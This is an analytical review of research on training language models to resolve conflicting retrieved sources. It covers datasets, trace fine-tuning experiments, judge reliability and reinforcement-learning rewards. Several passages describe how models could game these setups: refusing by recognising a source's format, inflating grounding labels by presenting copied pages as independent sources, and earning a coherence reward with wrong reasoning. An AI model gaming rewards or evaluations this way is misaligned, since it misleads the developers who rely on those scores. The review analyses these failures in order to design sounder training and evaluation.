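The most realistic conflicts come from ordinary web searches, where snippets have the dates, credit lines and mixed quality that a deployed model will have to handle. But the question alone can reveal the type of conflict. The test set includes 137 questions from ConflictingQA, a collection of contentious questions. Of these, 73 involve conflicting opinions and only one involves outdated information. A model trained on such a mixture could learn to predict the type from the question without reading the snippets.

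Refusal examples can have a similar giveaway. Trust-Align supplied them for both training and testing, and the test examples keep Trust-Align's format for web addresses. If the training examples do too, a model could learn to refuse whenever it recognises the format, and this shortcut would raise its test score.

Dated versions of a Wikipedia article provide a more controlled conflict. A developer could pair a version from 2024, when Saturn had 146 confirmed moons, with one from late 2025, when it had 274. Each number was correct at the time, and the dates show which is newer. Mishra and colleagues built 78 of their test examples from such pairs, nearly half of those with outdated information.

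A model trained only on these pairs could learn that the newest text is always right. It could also learn to infer the label from the layout, because all 78 examples have the same conflict type and each has four snippets from a single website. The method can also mislabel examples, since an editor may have changed a number that was wrong from the start. The earlier version would then be a factual error, not outdated information.

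Entity substitution can produce many more conflicts. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. A developer can give the model both versions to create a conflict between snippets.

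The replacement answer can come from other answers in the dataset, or from a wider list filtered by popularity. It can also be of the wrong type, such as a date instead of a place. A fourth method uses another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This creates no conflict, so it is useful for teaching a model that different words can express the same answer.

Altered passages often contain signs of the change. Human raters judged 84% of the replacements from the same dataset to be grammatical, compared with 98% of the original answers. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) also reports that substitution can affect a passage's grammar. Substitution can also make a passage inconsistent. If 274 were changed to 412 in a report on Saturn's moons, the report would still give the old total of 146 and the 128 new moons, which add up to 274.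 A model could learn to look for such errors, which a real outdated page would not have.

A model can also detect the false version from memory, because it already associates Germany with the First World War. Detection is harder when the replacement is plausible. In one set of questions in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models favoured the replacement more when it was a valid alternative than when it was random.

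The share of altered passages also matters. In the same paper's main set of questions, changing a quarter of the passages left the original answer ahead by 67.35% to 9.51%. Changing three quarters put the substitute ahead by 48.84% to 21.85%. If a developer always altered a minority of the snippets, a model could get a perfect score by picking the answer that most snippets support.

The training target also has to change with the purpose. Longpre and colleagues wanted models to follow the text they were given, so they treated the substituted answer as correct. A developer training a model to reject false snippets would mark that answer as wrong. Mixing the two kinds of example without specifying the task to the model would reward it for following an altered passage in some examples and penalise it for doing so in others.

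Combining all three sources of conflict helps only if the mixture includes examples in which each shortcut fails. Trusting the newest snippet, for example, gives the wrong answer to the question about Saturn's moons in April 2025. It would also give the wrong answer to a question about today if the most recent page contained a false number, provided another snippet gave good grounds for rejecting that number.

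## Fine-tuning on written traces: the experiments

Researchers can test whether traces are worth writing by fine-tuning one copy of a model on answers alone and another on answers and traces, then giving both the same conflicting snippets. An early study did this with one-sentence explanations, and a larger 2026 study used the three-stage trace.

### One-sentence explanations

People wrote the explanations in the early study. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) built the QACC dataset from factual questions labelled unambiguous in an earlier dataset. For each question, they kept up to ten Google search snippets. An annotator listed the answers in the snippets, chose the correct one and explained the choice in a sentence.

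About 25% of the questions had extracts with different answers. This figure probably overstates how often sources contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues counted any difference as a conflict. Their instructions to annotators use the example of a question about when Croatia finished third in the World Cup, where some extracts give 1998, some 2022 and some both, even though Croatia came third in both years. Short extracts can also create disagreements that the full pages would clear up, as with the Toyota question.

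The annotators' most common reason for choosing an answer was that the most extracts supported it. They also relied on trusted sources and common sense, and less often on dates. Training on such explanations could teach a model to pick the most frequent answer, which is wrong for Saturn. The most frequent answer also often had little support, with at least half of the extracts agreeing on it in only 29% of the conflicting questions.

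The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, on roughly 700 of these questions and tested it on 813 others. Their published percentages correspond to the following numbers of answers that exactly matched the expected one:

| Phi-3 Medium | Conflicting questions (207) | Other questions (606) | All (813) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, plain prompt | 88 | 315 | 403 |
| Untuned, prompted to explain first | 90 | 338 | 428 |
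| Trained on answers | 92 | 311 | 403 |
| Trained on answers, told to follow the majority | 92 | 339 | 431 |
| Trained to explain, then answer | 98 | 347 | 445 |
| Trained to spot "perturbed" extracts | 79 | 297 | 376 |

Compared with answer-only training, training with explanations raised exact match on the conflicting questions from 44.44% to 47.34%. That is six more correct answers out of 207, which could easily be chance. On the other questions, exact match rose from 51.32% to 57.26%, or 36 more correct answers. The explanations probably improved something more general than conflict resolution, such as how the model reads extracts or words its answers. If they had mainly taught it to resolve conflicts, the gain should have been larger on the conflicting questions.

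Much of the gain did not require human explanations. Answer-only training with an added instruction to follow the majority produced 28 of the 42 extra correct answers, and prompting the untuned model to explain itself produced 25. The prompted model came closer still on F1, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words. On the conflicting questions, it scored 59.57, and the model trained on explanations scored 59.61. Compared with prompting, training on explanations may therefore have mostly made the wording of answers more exact.

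Liu and colleagues also trained a version that answered first and explained afterwards. It matched 53.75% of the expected answers, compared with 54.74% for the version that explained first, and its F1 was slightly higher. A model cannot base its answer on an explanation it has not yet written, so this result favours the view that traces work as a training signal. But the untuned model also got 15 more exact matches when given a worked example with the explanation at the end, so some of the effect may come from the format.

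Training the model to identify "perturbed" extracts reduced its exact match on conflicting questions to 38.16%. The training data labelled every extract containing a wrong answer as perturbed, although nobody had tampered with the pages. The researchers attribute the drop to applying a method designed for altered text to natural disagreements. Labelling the 2025 article about Saturn as misinformation would be a similar mistake.

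The benefit of explanations carried over to another test. The researchers took 3,610 questions and replaced the answer in none, a quarter or half of the extracts. The model trained on explanations led the one trained on answers by 3.1, 3.5 and 3.5 percentage points respectively. With this many questions, the leads are unlikely to be due to chance. The lead was almost as large when no extract had been altered, which again suggests a general improvement.

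### Four scores for a full trace

Mishra and colleagues tested the three-stage trace on 736 questions, using four scores that each range from 0 to 1. The snippets contain answers to 608 of the questions, and the model should refuse to answer the other 128.

Refusal F1 measures whether the model refuses at the right times. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's refusals that were right, and recall, the share of required refusals that it made:

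F1 = 2 × correct refusals / (refusals made + refusals required).

A model that makes 100 of the 128 required refusals and wrongly refuses 50 other questions scores 200/278, or 0.72. A model that never refuses scores 0, although not refusing is the right choice on 82.6% of the questions.

Behaviour adherence is the share of responses that take the form their conflict type requires, such as giving the current figure when others are out of date. It does not measure whether the facts are right. A response that called 274 the current number of moons and 145 an old one might pass.

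Factual grounding is the average share of claims in a response that cite a snippet supporting them. For example, a response scores 0.5 if it says that Saturn has 293 moons, citing the official count, and adds without a citation that the total was once 274. The uncited claim gets no credit, even though it is true and a snippet supports it.

Single-truth recall measures whether the response states the correct answer as its conclusion. "Saturn has 293 moons" passes, but a response that lists 293, 274 and 145 as possible totals does not. The score covers the 487 answerable questions that have one correct conclusion and a reference answer. A refusal on any of these scores 0.

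A fixed rule calculates refusal F1. For the other scores, three language models vote, and the largest, Qwen3.5-397B, has more weight than the other two combined. To check them, four people reviewed 350 responses. The table gives the raw agreement and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Score | Judges agree with people (%) | κ, judges and people | κ, two people |
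|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 89.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Single-truth recall | 90.8 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Behaviour adherence | 74.5 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

On grounding and recall, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The behaviour adherence scores are much less reliable. Chance would produce about 57% agreement, so the observed 74.5% is only modestly better. On misinformation, κ was only 0.15, so the score is very weak evidence of whether a model handles false sources properly.

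The grounding judges also had instructions to count a snippet as support when in doubt, so the grounding scores are probably higher than a strict reader would give.

### Trace training against untuned models

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each on the same 862 source examples plus a few dozen extra ones. They tested each model before and after training with three prompts. The longest, at 1,965 words, describes the trace format, the conflict types and the rules for refusing. A 195-word prompt summarizes these. The shortest, at 40 words, instructs the model to answer only from the documents, combine partial evidence and abstain if a necessary gap remains.

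Most test questions came with five snippets, two from the top half of the ten pages kept from each search and three from the bottom half. A model could not do well by reading only the highest-ranked result.

Each cell below gives the score of the untuned model and then the score after trace training.

| Model | Prompt length (words) | Refusal F1 | Factual grounding | Single-truth recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
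| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,965 | 0.429 → 0.911 | 0.617 → 0.838 | 0.561 → 0.687 |
| | 195 | 0.361 → 0.906 | 0.651 → 0.829 | 0.648 → 0.693 |
| | 40 | 0.031 → 0.881 | 0.031 → 0.837 | 0.757 → 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,965 | 0.367 → 0.905 | 0.851 → 0.812 | 0.733 → 0.749 |
| | 195 | 0.389 → 0.901 | 0.864 → 0.814 | 0.780 → 0.758 |
| | 40 | 0.015 → 0.911 | 0.108 → 0.822 | 0.773 → 0.738 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,965 | 0.255 → 0.926 | 0.705 → 0.852 | 0.634 → 0.727 |
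| | 195 | 0.030 → 0.930 | 0.897 → 0.849 | 0.720 → 0.705 |
| | 40 | 0.015 → 0.934 | 0.074 → 0.857 | 0.710 → 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,965 | 0.352 → 0.826 | 0.624 → 0.796 | 0.563 → 0.644 |
| | 195 | 0.200 → 0.831 | 0.739 → 0.762 | 0.590 → 0.613 |
| | 40 | 0.000 → 0.839 | 0.079 → 0.792 | 0.700 → 0.627 |

Fine-tuning improved refusal in every configuration, and the worst fine-tuned score is almost twice the best untuned one. Prompting alone was much less effective. With the longest prompt, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B made 81 of the 128 required refusals but also refused 169 questions it should have answered. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, models made between 32 (Llama) and 85 (Mistral) of the required refusals, and prompting with Chain-of-Note produced none.

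The grounding results depend heavily on the prompt. The 40-word prompt doesn't mention citations, so the untuned models rarely gave any and scored close to zero. With the 195-word prompt, which includes a request for citations, the untuned Llama model scored 0.897, higher than any trained model in the table. Trace training mainly increased how often models cited something. The share of cited snippets that were relevant rose by only 0.003 on average.

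Untuned models also lose grounding points when they answer questions they should have refused, because the snippets for those questions contain little to cite. Mishra and colleagues therefore estimated grounding on the answerable questions that each model answered. Trace training was clearly ahead in six of the 12 configurations, including all four with the 40-word prompt.

The results give little evidence that training made the models better at finding the correct answer. Single-truth recall rose in only seven of the 12 configurations. When each model uses its best prompt, the untuned version scores higher for three of the four models. The exception is Llama, whose tuned version leads by less than one point. The researchers report measurement noise of ±0.034 for the benchmark.

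Extra refusals explain part of the drop in recall. With the 40-word prompt, recall for Qwen2.5-7B fell by 7.1 points after trace training. The trained model refused 18 answerable questions, which could have lowered recall by at most 3.7 points. The rest of the drop must come from responses that gave a wrong answer or did not commit to the right one.

Behaviour adherence rose in 11 of 12 configurations. Every change was smaller than the 25.5% rate at which judges and people disagreed, so Mishra and colleagues base their conclusion only on the consistent direction of the changes.

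Training also made the models much less dependent on instructions. The difference between their scores with a 40-word prompt and a 1,965-word prompt was within the noise, so a developer could avoid sending the long prompt with every question.

### Trace training against answer-only training

Untuned models are a weak comparison because a model can learn when to refuse and how to cite from the final responses alone. Mishra and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the final responses, including citations and the fixed refusal sentence, but without the traces.

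The results below are for the 40-word prompt, which gives the model little help beyond its training. The numbers of refusals were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model and training | Correct refusals (of 128) | Mistaken refusals (of 608) | Refusal F1 | Factual grounding | Single-truth recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 1 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.074 | 0.710 |
| Llama, answers only | 119 | 52 | 0.796 | 0.718 | 0.696 |
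| Llama, traces | 127 | 17 | 0.934 | 0.857 | 0.714 |
| Qwen, untuned | 2 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.757 |
| Qwen, answers only | 107 | 53 | 0.743 | 0.683 | 0.613 |
| Qwen, traces | 115 | 18 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.686 |

Training on answers alone, without traces, produced most of the improvement in refusal. Training with traces raised Llama's refusal F1 by 0.919 over the untuned model, and answer-only training raised it by 0.781, or 85% as much. For Qwen, the figure was 84%. Answer-only training also produced just over 80% of the rise in grounding for each model.

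The traces mainly prevented unnecessary refusals. In both models, trace training led to eight more correct refusals and 35 fewer mistaken ones than answer-only training. This may be because the verdicts in a trace connect each refusal to a lack of supporting evidence, while answer-only examples contain refusals without the reasons for them.

Avoiding mistaken refusals also helps the other scores. Recall was 7.3 points higher with traces than with answers alone for Qwen, and 1.7 points higher for Llama. If all 35 questions that Qwen no longer refused were among the 487 that count for recall, and it answered them all correctly, they would add 7.2 points. Fewer mistaken refusals could therefore account for nearly all of Qwen's gain. The comparison doesn't show that traces made either model better at choosing between conflicting answers.

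The evidence for an advantage in grounding is stronger. Traces raised the grounding score by 13.9 points for Llama and 15.4 for Qwen. Some of this gain also comes from refusals, because a mistaken refusal scores zero for grounding. On the answerable questions that each version answered, the published figures imply a lead of 8 to 10 points for Llama and 8 to 14 for Qwen, depending on how the models scored on questions they should have refused. Even 8 points is well above the measurement noise.

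Behaviour adherence was 7.4 points higher for Llama and 3.6 points higher for Qwen. The judges disagreed with people too often for either difference to be safely interpreted by itself.

### What else differed between the two trainings

The trace-trained models were also trained on examples that required only the verdicts or only the conflict type. Including these, trace training used 12,659 examples for Qwen and 13,349 for Llama, compared with 10,344 for answer-only training. Many of these examples repeat the same questions with different prompts or tasks. The trace runs also included 27 extra source examples for Qwen and 48 for Llama.

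Hsieh and colleagues found that training a model to write rationales as a separate task helped more than training it to write the rationale and answer in one text. The advantage here might likewise come from the verdict and conflict-type tasks. Training a model on those tasks and on answers, but never on a complete trace, would test this. As it stands, the result supports training on the whole mixture over training on answers alone.

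The two kinds of model also wrote different amounts at test time. With the 40-word prompt, the average output was 2,425 characters for Llama with traces and 241 with answers only. For Qwen the averages were 2,495 and 254. Writing about ten times as much text gives the trace-trained model more room to compute before it answers, so the experiment cannot separate this benefit from better training. Testing the trace-trained model without its trace, as Shi and colleagues did with rationales, would help separate the two.

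The extra length also costs time and money, though less than other methods that reason in writing. Outputs averaged 2,093 characters when Qwen was prompted with step-by-step examples, and 1,828 with Chain-of-Note. Answer-only training doesn't guarantee short responses. An answer-only version of Mistral-7B averaged 1,545 characters, compared with 2,575 for the version trained on traces.

The refusal scores are also weaker evidence because the training and test refusals both come from Trust-Align. In the benchmark, all 128 Trust-Align questions require a refusal and all 608 others have an answer, so a model could get a perfect refusal score just by recognising the source. Models given answer-only training could learn the same shortcut, which may be one reason they did so well.

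The trace-trained models seem to have based their refusals partly on the evidence, not only on recognising the source. For the answerable questions they wrongly refused, annotators had given an average of 12% to 20% of the snippets the verdict "supports", compared with 41% to 43% for the questions the models answered. Testing how well refusal works elsewhere would require refusal questions from a new source.

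The comparison may also change for models that already reason before they answer, because training them on answers alone can make them stop reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies this loss in small reasoning models. If such a model does better after training on traces than after training on answers alone, the difference could reflect damage from the answer-only data as well as a benefit from the traces.

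### Supplying the correct notes or conflict label

Mishra and colleagues also tested which stage of the trace limits the result. They gave the trained models the annotators' notes on every snippet, the annotators' conflict label, or both, but the models still had to produce the final answer. These are oracle tests because they supply information unavailable in normal use.

The notes raised grounding in all 12 configurations, by an average of 0.047. Single-truth recall rose by 0.026 on average but fell or stayed level in three configurations, so the increase could be due to chance. The notes hardly affected whether the model answered or refused.

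Part of the grounding gain was almost guaranteed by the test's design. A citation counts only if the annotators marked the snippet as supporting or partially supporting an answer. The notes contain those same verdicts, so the model learns from them which citations can count.

Even with these notes, average recall was only about 0.72, so the models failed to state the correct answer on more than a quarter of the questions that had one. Better assessment of single snippets would not fix most of these errors. The models may struggle to compare the snippets and commit to an answer, although some of the notes and reference answers may also be wrong.

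Supplying the correct conflict label made even less difference. In tests on three of the four models, it raised behaviour adherence by an average of 0.013 and had no clear effect on any other score. Cattan and colleagues found an average gain of 24 points when they supplied the label to untuned models. Trace-trained models may already have learned the form of answer that each kind of question requires, or they may make little use of the label. The weak agreement between judges and people makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

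Supplying the label lowered grounding by 0.238 on average for the untuned models in this study. Extra information about a conflict can therefore reduce grounding in a model that has not been trained to use it.

### How the results changed from the first version

The study's first version, *From Facts to Conclusions* (December 2025), reported far larger gains. In that version, Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers rose from 0.069 to 0.883 after trace training, and its behaviour adherence rose from 0.074 to 0.722.

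That version tested only 54 questions. Eight of them called for a refusal, and every trained model got all eight right. The untuned Qwen model refused 41 of the 54, which explains most of its very low score. On the new benchmark, the same untuned model's recall was between 0.561 and 0.757, depending on the prompt. The two versions measure correct answers differently, but the low starting score on the 54 questions clearly exaggerated the benefit of training.

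The revised study, from November 2026, has nearly 14 times as many test questions as the earlier version, and four models instead of two. It also adds the human check on the judges and the comparison with answer-only training. Without that comparison, the earlier results could not show how much of the gain came from traces.

The first version did show that training taught the models to fill in the conflict label in the right format but did little or nothing to help them choose the right one. Qwen predicted the conflict type correctly for 42% of the questions before training and 37% after, while Mistral went from 43% to 44%. With 54 questions, differences of a few points are well within chance.

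### Training on candidates from a debate

A model can also be trained on material from traces without learning to write the traces themselves. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, had models debate a question and used the answers that came up during the debate. The method mostly concerns conflicts between retrieved text and model memory.

The model being trained proposes answers, a larger model criticises them, and a third decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. The researchers then compare the proposed answers with the known correct one. If the model being trained changed its answer to the Saturn question from 274 to 293, 293 would become a positive example and 274 a negative one. The model is not trained to reproduce the transcript.

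In simplified form, with y⁺ as the correct answer and y⁻ as a wrong one, the loss is

−log p(y⁺ | q, D) − λ log(1 − p(y⁻ | q, D)),

where λ sets the weight of the wrong answer. If the model gives 274 a probability of 0.6, the second logarithm contributes 0.92 before weighting. At a probability of 0.1, it contributes only 0.11. Ordinary answer-only training has no term that targets a particular tempting mistake.

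The researchers added a loss to stop models from ending an answer too soon. Without it, a model might write "Consor" when the expected answer was "Consort of the United Kingdom". Such an answer scores zero on exact match even if the model has chosen the right source.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.5% with the full method and 48.7% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on six sets of questions, half with correct text and half with misleading text. Huang and colleagues do not describe what the fine-tuning baseline was trained on, so it is unclear whether it is a fair answer-only comparison.

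Their tests with parts of the method removed are more informative:

| Version of the method | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 65.5 |
| The same model plays every role in the debate | 64.1 |
| No debate | 62.7 |
| No loss for incomplete answers | 61.4 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 48.7 |

The version without a debate took its candidate answers from the untuned model, once with the retrieved text and once without it. It kept the rest of the method and still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 14 points. The debate added 2.8 points, about a sixth of the total lead. Preventing incomplete answers added 4.1 points, more than the debate did.

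Another test used passages that contradicted each other, which is closer to the Saturn case. Qwen scored 90.6% with the full method and 68.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.6% and 70.1%. The researchers did not repeat this test without the debate, so the source of the gain is unclear.

The gains were smaller and less consistent on three sets of questions that require finding and combining facts from several passages, with distracting passages mixed in. On two of them, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning with both models, by 0.6 to 5.2 points. On the third, HotPotQA, it scored 0.9 points lower with Qwen and 2.4 lower with Llama. The known wrong answers show a model which candidates to avoid, but not how to connect one passage to another.

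## Rewarding the reasoning with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't require developers to have a written trace for every question, but they need a good way to score the model's attempts. Scoring only the final answer leaves the reasoning unsupervised, but if the score also covers the reasoning, the model may find ways to score well without reasoning better.

### What an answer reward misses

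Zhao and colleagues, who audited Tencent's search assistant, illustrate the first problem with four responses that all give the year 1945. The first cites two independent sources, and the second cites three pages that trace back to the same evidence. The third ignores conflicting evidence among the retrieved documents, and the fourth cites conflicting evidence as if it supported the date. An outcome reward scores all four as 1, so GRPO can't favour the response that used its sources well.

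In the audit, 33.2% of accepted answers cited several pages that all traced back to one origin, and another 10.5% had no valid citation or relied on a single source. The sources conflicted in 54 of the remaining 144 answers. The assistant ignored the conflict in 32 of these and passed every check in only five. The data come from one mainly Chinese-language service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

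### Six checks in order

Zhao and colleagues designed a decision tree called cross-source evidence grounding (CSEG) to score these differences. A judge model works through up to six layers and stops at the first one the answer fails. The answer's label is the number of that layer, or 7 if it passes every layer.

| Layer | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing, relevant document for its main claim |
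| 2 | Support the claim with at least two cited documents |
| 3 | Draw that support from at least two evidence roots |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict among the retrieved documents |
| 5 | If the sources agree, keep their conditions and limits; if they conflict, state which source supports which position |
| 6 | For conflicts only, weigh authority, recency and internal consistency |

An answer can pass layer 6 without choosing a side if it explains what evidence is missing. The reward is

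(label − 1) / 6.

The "1945" answer with three copied citations gets a label of 3 and a reward of 1/3. The answer that ignores a conflict gets a label of 4 and a reward of 1/2, provided its own support is independent.

The judge reads the question, the documents and the final answer, but not the reasoning trace. CSEG therefore rewards how the answer uses evidence, and the model may be able to earn that reward without reasoning better.

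The Saturn question shows why this reward can't replace an answer check. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 293, and cites the official count. No other snippet supports that number, so the answer fails at layer 2 and earns 1/6. If the model gives the outdated answer, 274, and cites the news report and its copy, the answer passes layer 2, fails at layer 3 and earns 1/3. The dates would show which number is current, but the judge doesn't consider them until layer 6, which neither answer reaches.

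Zhao and colleagues say that CSEG measures grounding in the retrieved documents rather than truth, and that developers should use it alongside an answer check. They left the answer check out of their own experiment to see what the grounding reward would do alone.

### Training the judge

Ordinary answers rarely test the deeper layers. For example, only two of the 256 audited answers failed at layer 6. Zhao and colleagues therefore took real questions and documents, added copied or conflicting documents where needed, and rewrote each answer to fail at a chosen layer or pass them all. They split each of the 4,607 resulting answers into one training example per layer.

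They trained the judge in two ways, separately and together. Supervised fine-tuning used reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. GRPO used no written reasoning and rewarded the correct verdict, with a penalty for unreadable output. These are the percentages of correct labels on a benchmark of 1,160 constructed answers:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 56.5 |
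| GRPO | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 83.9 | 83.3 |

Qwen3-32B scored 52.3% on the same benchmark, so the small models trained to copy its reasoning scored only slightly higher. After fine-tuning, the 8B model still approved almost every answer at the layer that checks whether conflicting claims have named sources. GRPO largely fixed this, raising that layer's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.94.

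These results favour reinforcement learning, but judging is an easy case for it because every training example has a known verdict and there are only a few possible verdicts. A model that answers questions has to write a whole response, and its reward comes from a judge that is wrong about one time in six on the benchmark.

### What the answering model learned

Zhao and colleagues used the 4B judge to train Qwen3-8B on 2,624 questions. The retrieved documents were fixed, so the model could change only its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the answers the model gave to 512 other questions before and after training. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with labels 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

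The published label counts also show where the improvement occurred. Each figure below is the percentage of answers that failed a layer, out of those that reached it.

| Layer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | 36.3 | 3.9 |
| 2. Several sources | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| 3. Independence | 43.3 | 35.2 |
| 4. Acknowledging conflict | 39.1 | 34.8 |
| 5. Combining or attributing claims | 54.1 | 59.7 |

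Most of the gain came from citing sources at all and citing more than one, and some of that gain was in formatting. In a separate test of the untuned Qwen3-4B, 74 of 256 reasoning traces included a plan to cite, but only eight of those 74 were followed by an answer with a citation marker.

Among answers that passed the first two layers, the share with labels 5 to 7 rose from 34.5% to 42.2%, a much smaller gain than the headline figure. The improvement in independence is probably real. The drop in missed conflicts is small enough to be due to chance, and layer 5 shows no improvement. These comparisons are rough because different answers reach the deeper layers after training, but they provide little evidence that the reward taught the model to handle disagreement.

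A model might also raise its label without using evidence better. To detect this, Zhao and colleagues define an "honest ceiling" for each question, which is the highest label an honest answer can get. If all the support for an answer comes from one root, the ceiling is 3. A higher label means either the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to present copies as independent sources.

They describe sorting the test questions by this ceiling but do not report the results, so some of the new labels above 3 could be inflated. Scoring with Gemini instead of the training judge reduces this risk, but Gemini used the same six-layer procedure, so an answer that misleads one judge may mislead the other.

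### Rewarding the better side's logic

CSEG does not score the reasoning trace, but *Disentangling Reasoning Logic to Resolve Explicit Knowledge Conflicts* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards it. In the paper's method, KCR (knowledge conflict reasoning), the model receives a question, two candidate answers and a text supporting each answer.

First, another language model turns each text into chains of entities and relations. For a question about who composed "Trombone Concerto", a chain for one side is "Rimsky-Korsakov → composer → composed → 1877 → Trombone Concerto", and the other side has similar chains for Johann Georg Albrechtsberger. The chains can come directly from the text or from a small knowledge graph made from it.

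The model being trained then writes its reasoning and an answer, which earn up to three points.

**Coherence.** An embedding model turns each step of the reasoning into a list of numbers, which a formula converts into a probability distribution D. The logic score adds up the Jensen–Shannon divergences between neighbouring steps:

l(R) = Σ JS(Dⱼ, Dⱼ₊₁).

The same formula gives a score for each side's chains. The model earns a point if its own score is closer to the correct side's:

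|l(model) − l(correct)| < |l(model) − l(wrong)|.

**Consistency.** The model earns a point if its reasoning and its answer both resemble the same side more than the other, whether or not that side is correct. The measure of resemblance is Levenshtein similarity, which depends on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other.

**Correctness.** The model earns a point for the right answer.

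The total is the reward for GRPO. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. The KCR figures are for whichever kind of chain worked better.

| Model | Test | Without the texts | With both texts, untuned | With both texts, after KCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 17.6 | 49.6 | 87.5 |
| | StrategyQA | 46.4 | 51.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 12.5 | 48.5 | 86.7 |
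| | StrategyQA | 68.8 | 59.2 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | PopQA | 17.4 | 54.3 | 69.6 |
| | StrategyQA | 76.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |

Zheng and colleagues also compared KCR with supervised fine-tuning and with plain GRPO, using Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA. They report that KCR did significantly better than both and that the coherence reward contributed most. They show this comparison only in a chart without exact scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the 38-point gain on PopQA came from rewarding the reasoning.

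### What KCR's scores mean

The untuned PopQA scores look poor partly because of the task. The model is given two answers and told that only one is correct, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.5%, which suggests it could hardly tell the true texts from the false ones. The task also leaves out much of the work in the Saturn case, where the model has to find the candidate answers, discard the Jupiter snippet and notice the copy.

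On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the texts made both Qwen models worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8% without them, so its gain over ignoring the texts is 14.4 points, not 24. Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% without the texts and, after training, only 64.0% with them. The test set has only about 125 questions, so these scores are uncertain by several points.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the training setup. In the earlier version, *KCR* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B started from the same scores and trained with almost the same rewards, but reached only 72.2% on PopQA and 62.4% on StrategyQA. That version trained a small set of added weights, used smaller batches and ran on different software. Such differences may matter as much as the design of the reward.

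### How wrong reasoning can earn the coherence point

The logic score is a sum, so it tends to grow with the number of steps. It also contains nothing about which answer those steps support. In the trombone example, the correct side has eight chains and the other side has six. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every pair of neighbouring steps has a divergence of 0.1. The correct side then scores 0.7 and the wrong side 0.5, and four possible outputs earn these points:

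| Output | Coherence | Consistency | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps for Rimsky-Korsakov | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Six steps for Rimsky-Korsakov | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eight steps for Albrechtsberger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Six steps for Albrechtsberger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A wrong answer with eight steps gets the same reward as a right answer with six. Real divergences vary, so the number of steps isn't the only thing that matters, but a wrong argument can still get the point if its total is right.

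The reward can also fail to separate attempts. An attempt whose logic score is higher than both sides' scores is always closer to the higher of the two, so in this example every attempt scoring above 0.7 would earn the coherence point, regardless of its content. If every attempt in the group earned the point, it would cancel out when GRPO subtracted the average.

KCR can still improve accuracy, because the correctness point does depend on the answer. The coherence point might help by encouraging longer, step-by-step reasoning. Replacing it with a reward for writing the same number of steps as the correct side would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the logic in the chains would not be the cause of the improvement.

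### Learning how the false texts were made

Memory is unlikely to explain most of the PopQA gain, because Qwen2.5-7B answered only 12.5% of the questions correctly without the texts. Memory may have helped more than that figure suggests, since recognizing the right answer is easier than recalling it, but the model probably also learned to use something in the texts. That could be the quality of the evidence or a pattern in how the false texts were written.

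The trombone example suggests how the second could happen. The text for Rimsky-Korsakov gives the date and place of the premiere. The text for Albrechtsberger is vaguer and ends with the claim that the evidence confirms the answer. After training, Qwen chose Rimsky-Korsakov, partly because his text gave the year 1877 and the other supposedly gave no information about when the piece was composed, but the other text dates the piece to the late 1700s.

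Choosing the more precise text would work well across the dataset if the false texts were usually vaguer. It wouldn't help with Saturn, where the outdated counts are as precise as the current one. The trombone question is also a poor example of a conflict, because several composers, including Albrechtsberger, have written trombone concertos.

Zheng and colleagues divided each dataset into training, validation and test questions in a ratio of 8:1:1. This split prevents the model from memorizing the test answers. But the false texts in all three parts come from the same dataset, so a habit learned in training would also raise the test score.

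Zhao and colleagues found such a giveaway in an early version of their data. A simple rule based on date format, clean layout and length identified 90.5% of the documents they planted, without flagging any real ones. After they matched each planted document to the style of the documents around it, the rule identified none of them. Zheng and colleagues do not describe a similar control. A stronger test of KCR would use false texts from another source, or real pages that are out of date.

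The same concern applies to the comparison with larger models. GPT-5.1 with the Astute RAG prompts scored 66.9% on PopQA, below KCR's 7B model, but GPT-5.1 had not been trained on this dataset's false texts.

### Rewarding attempts to prove an answer wrong

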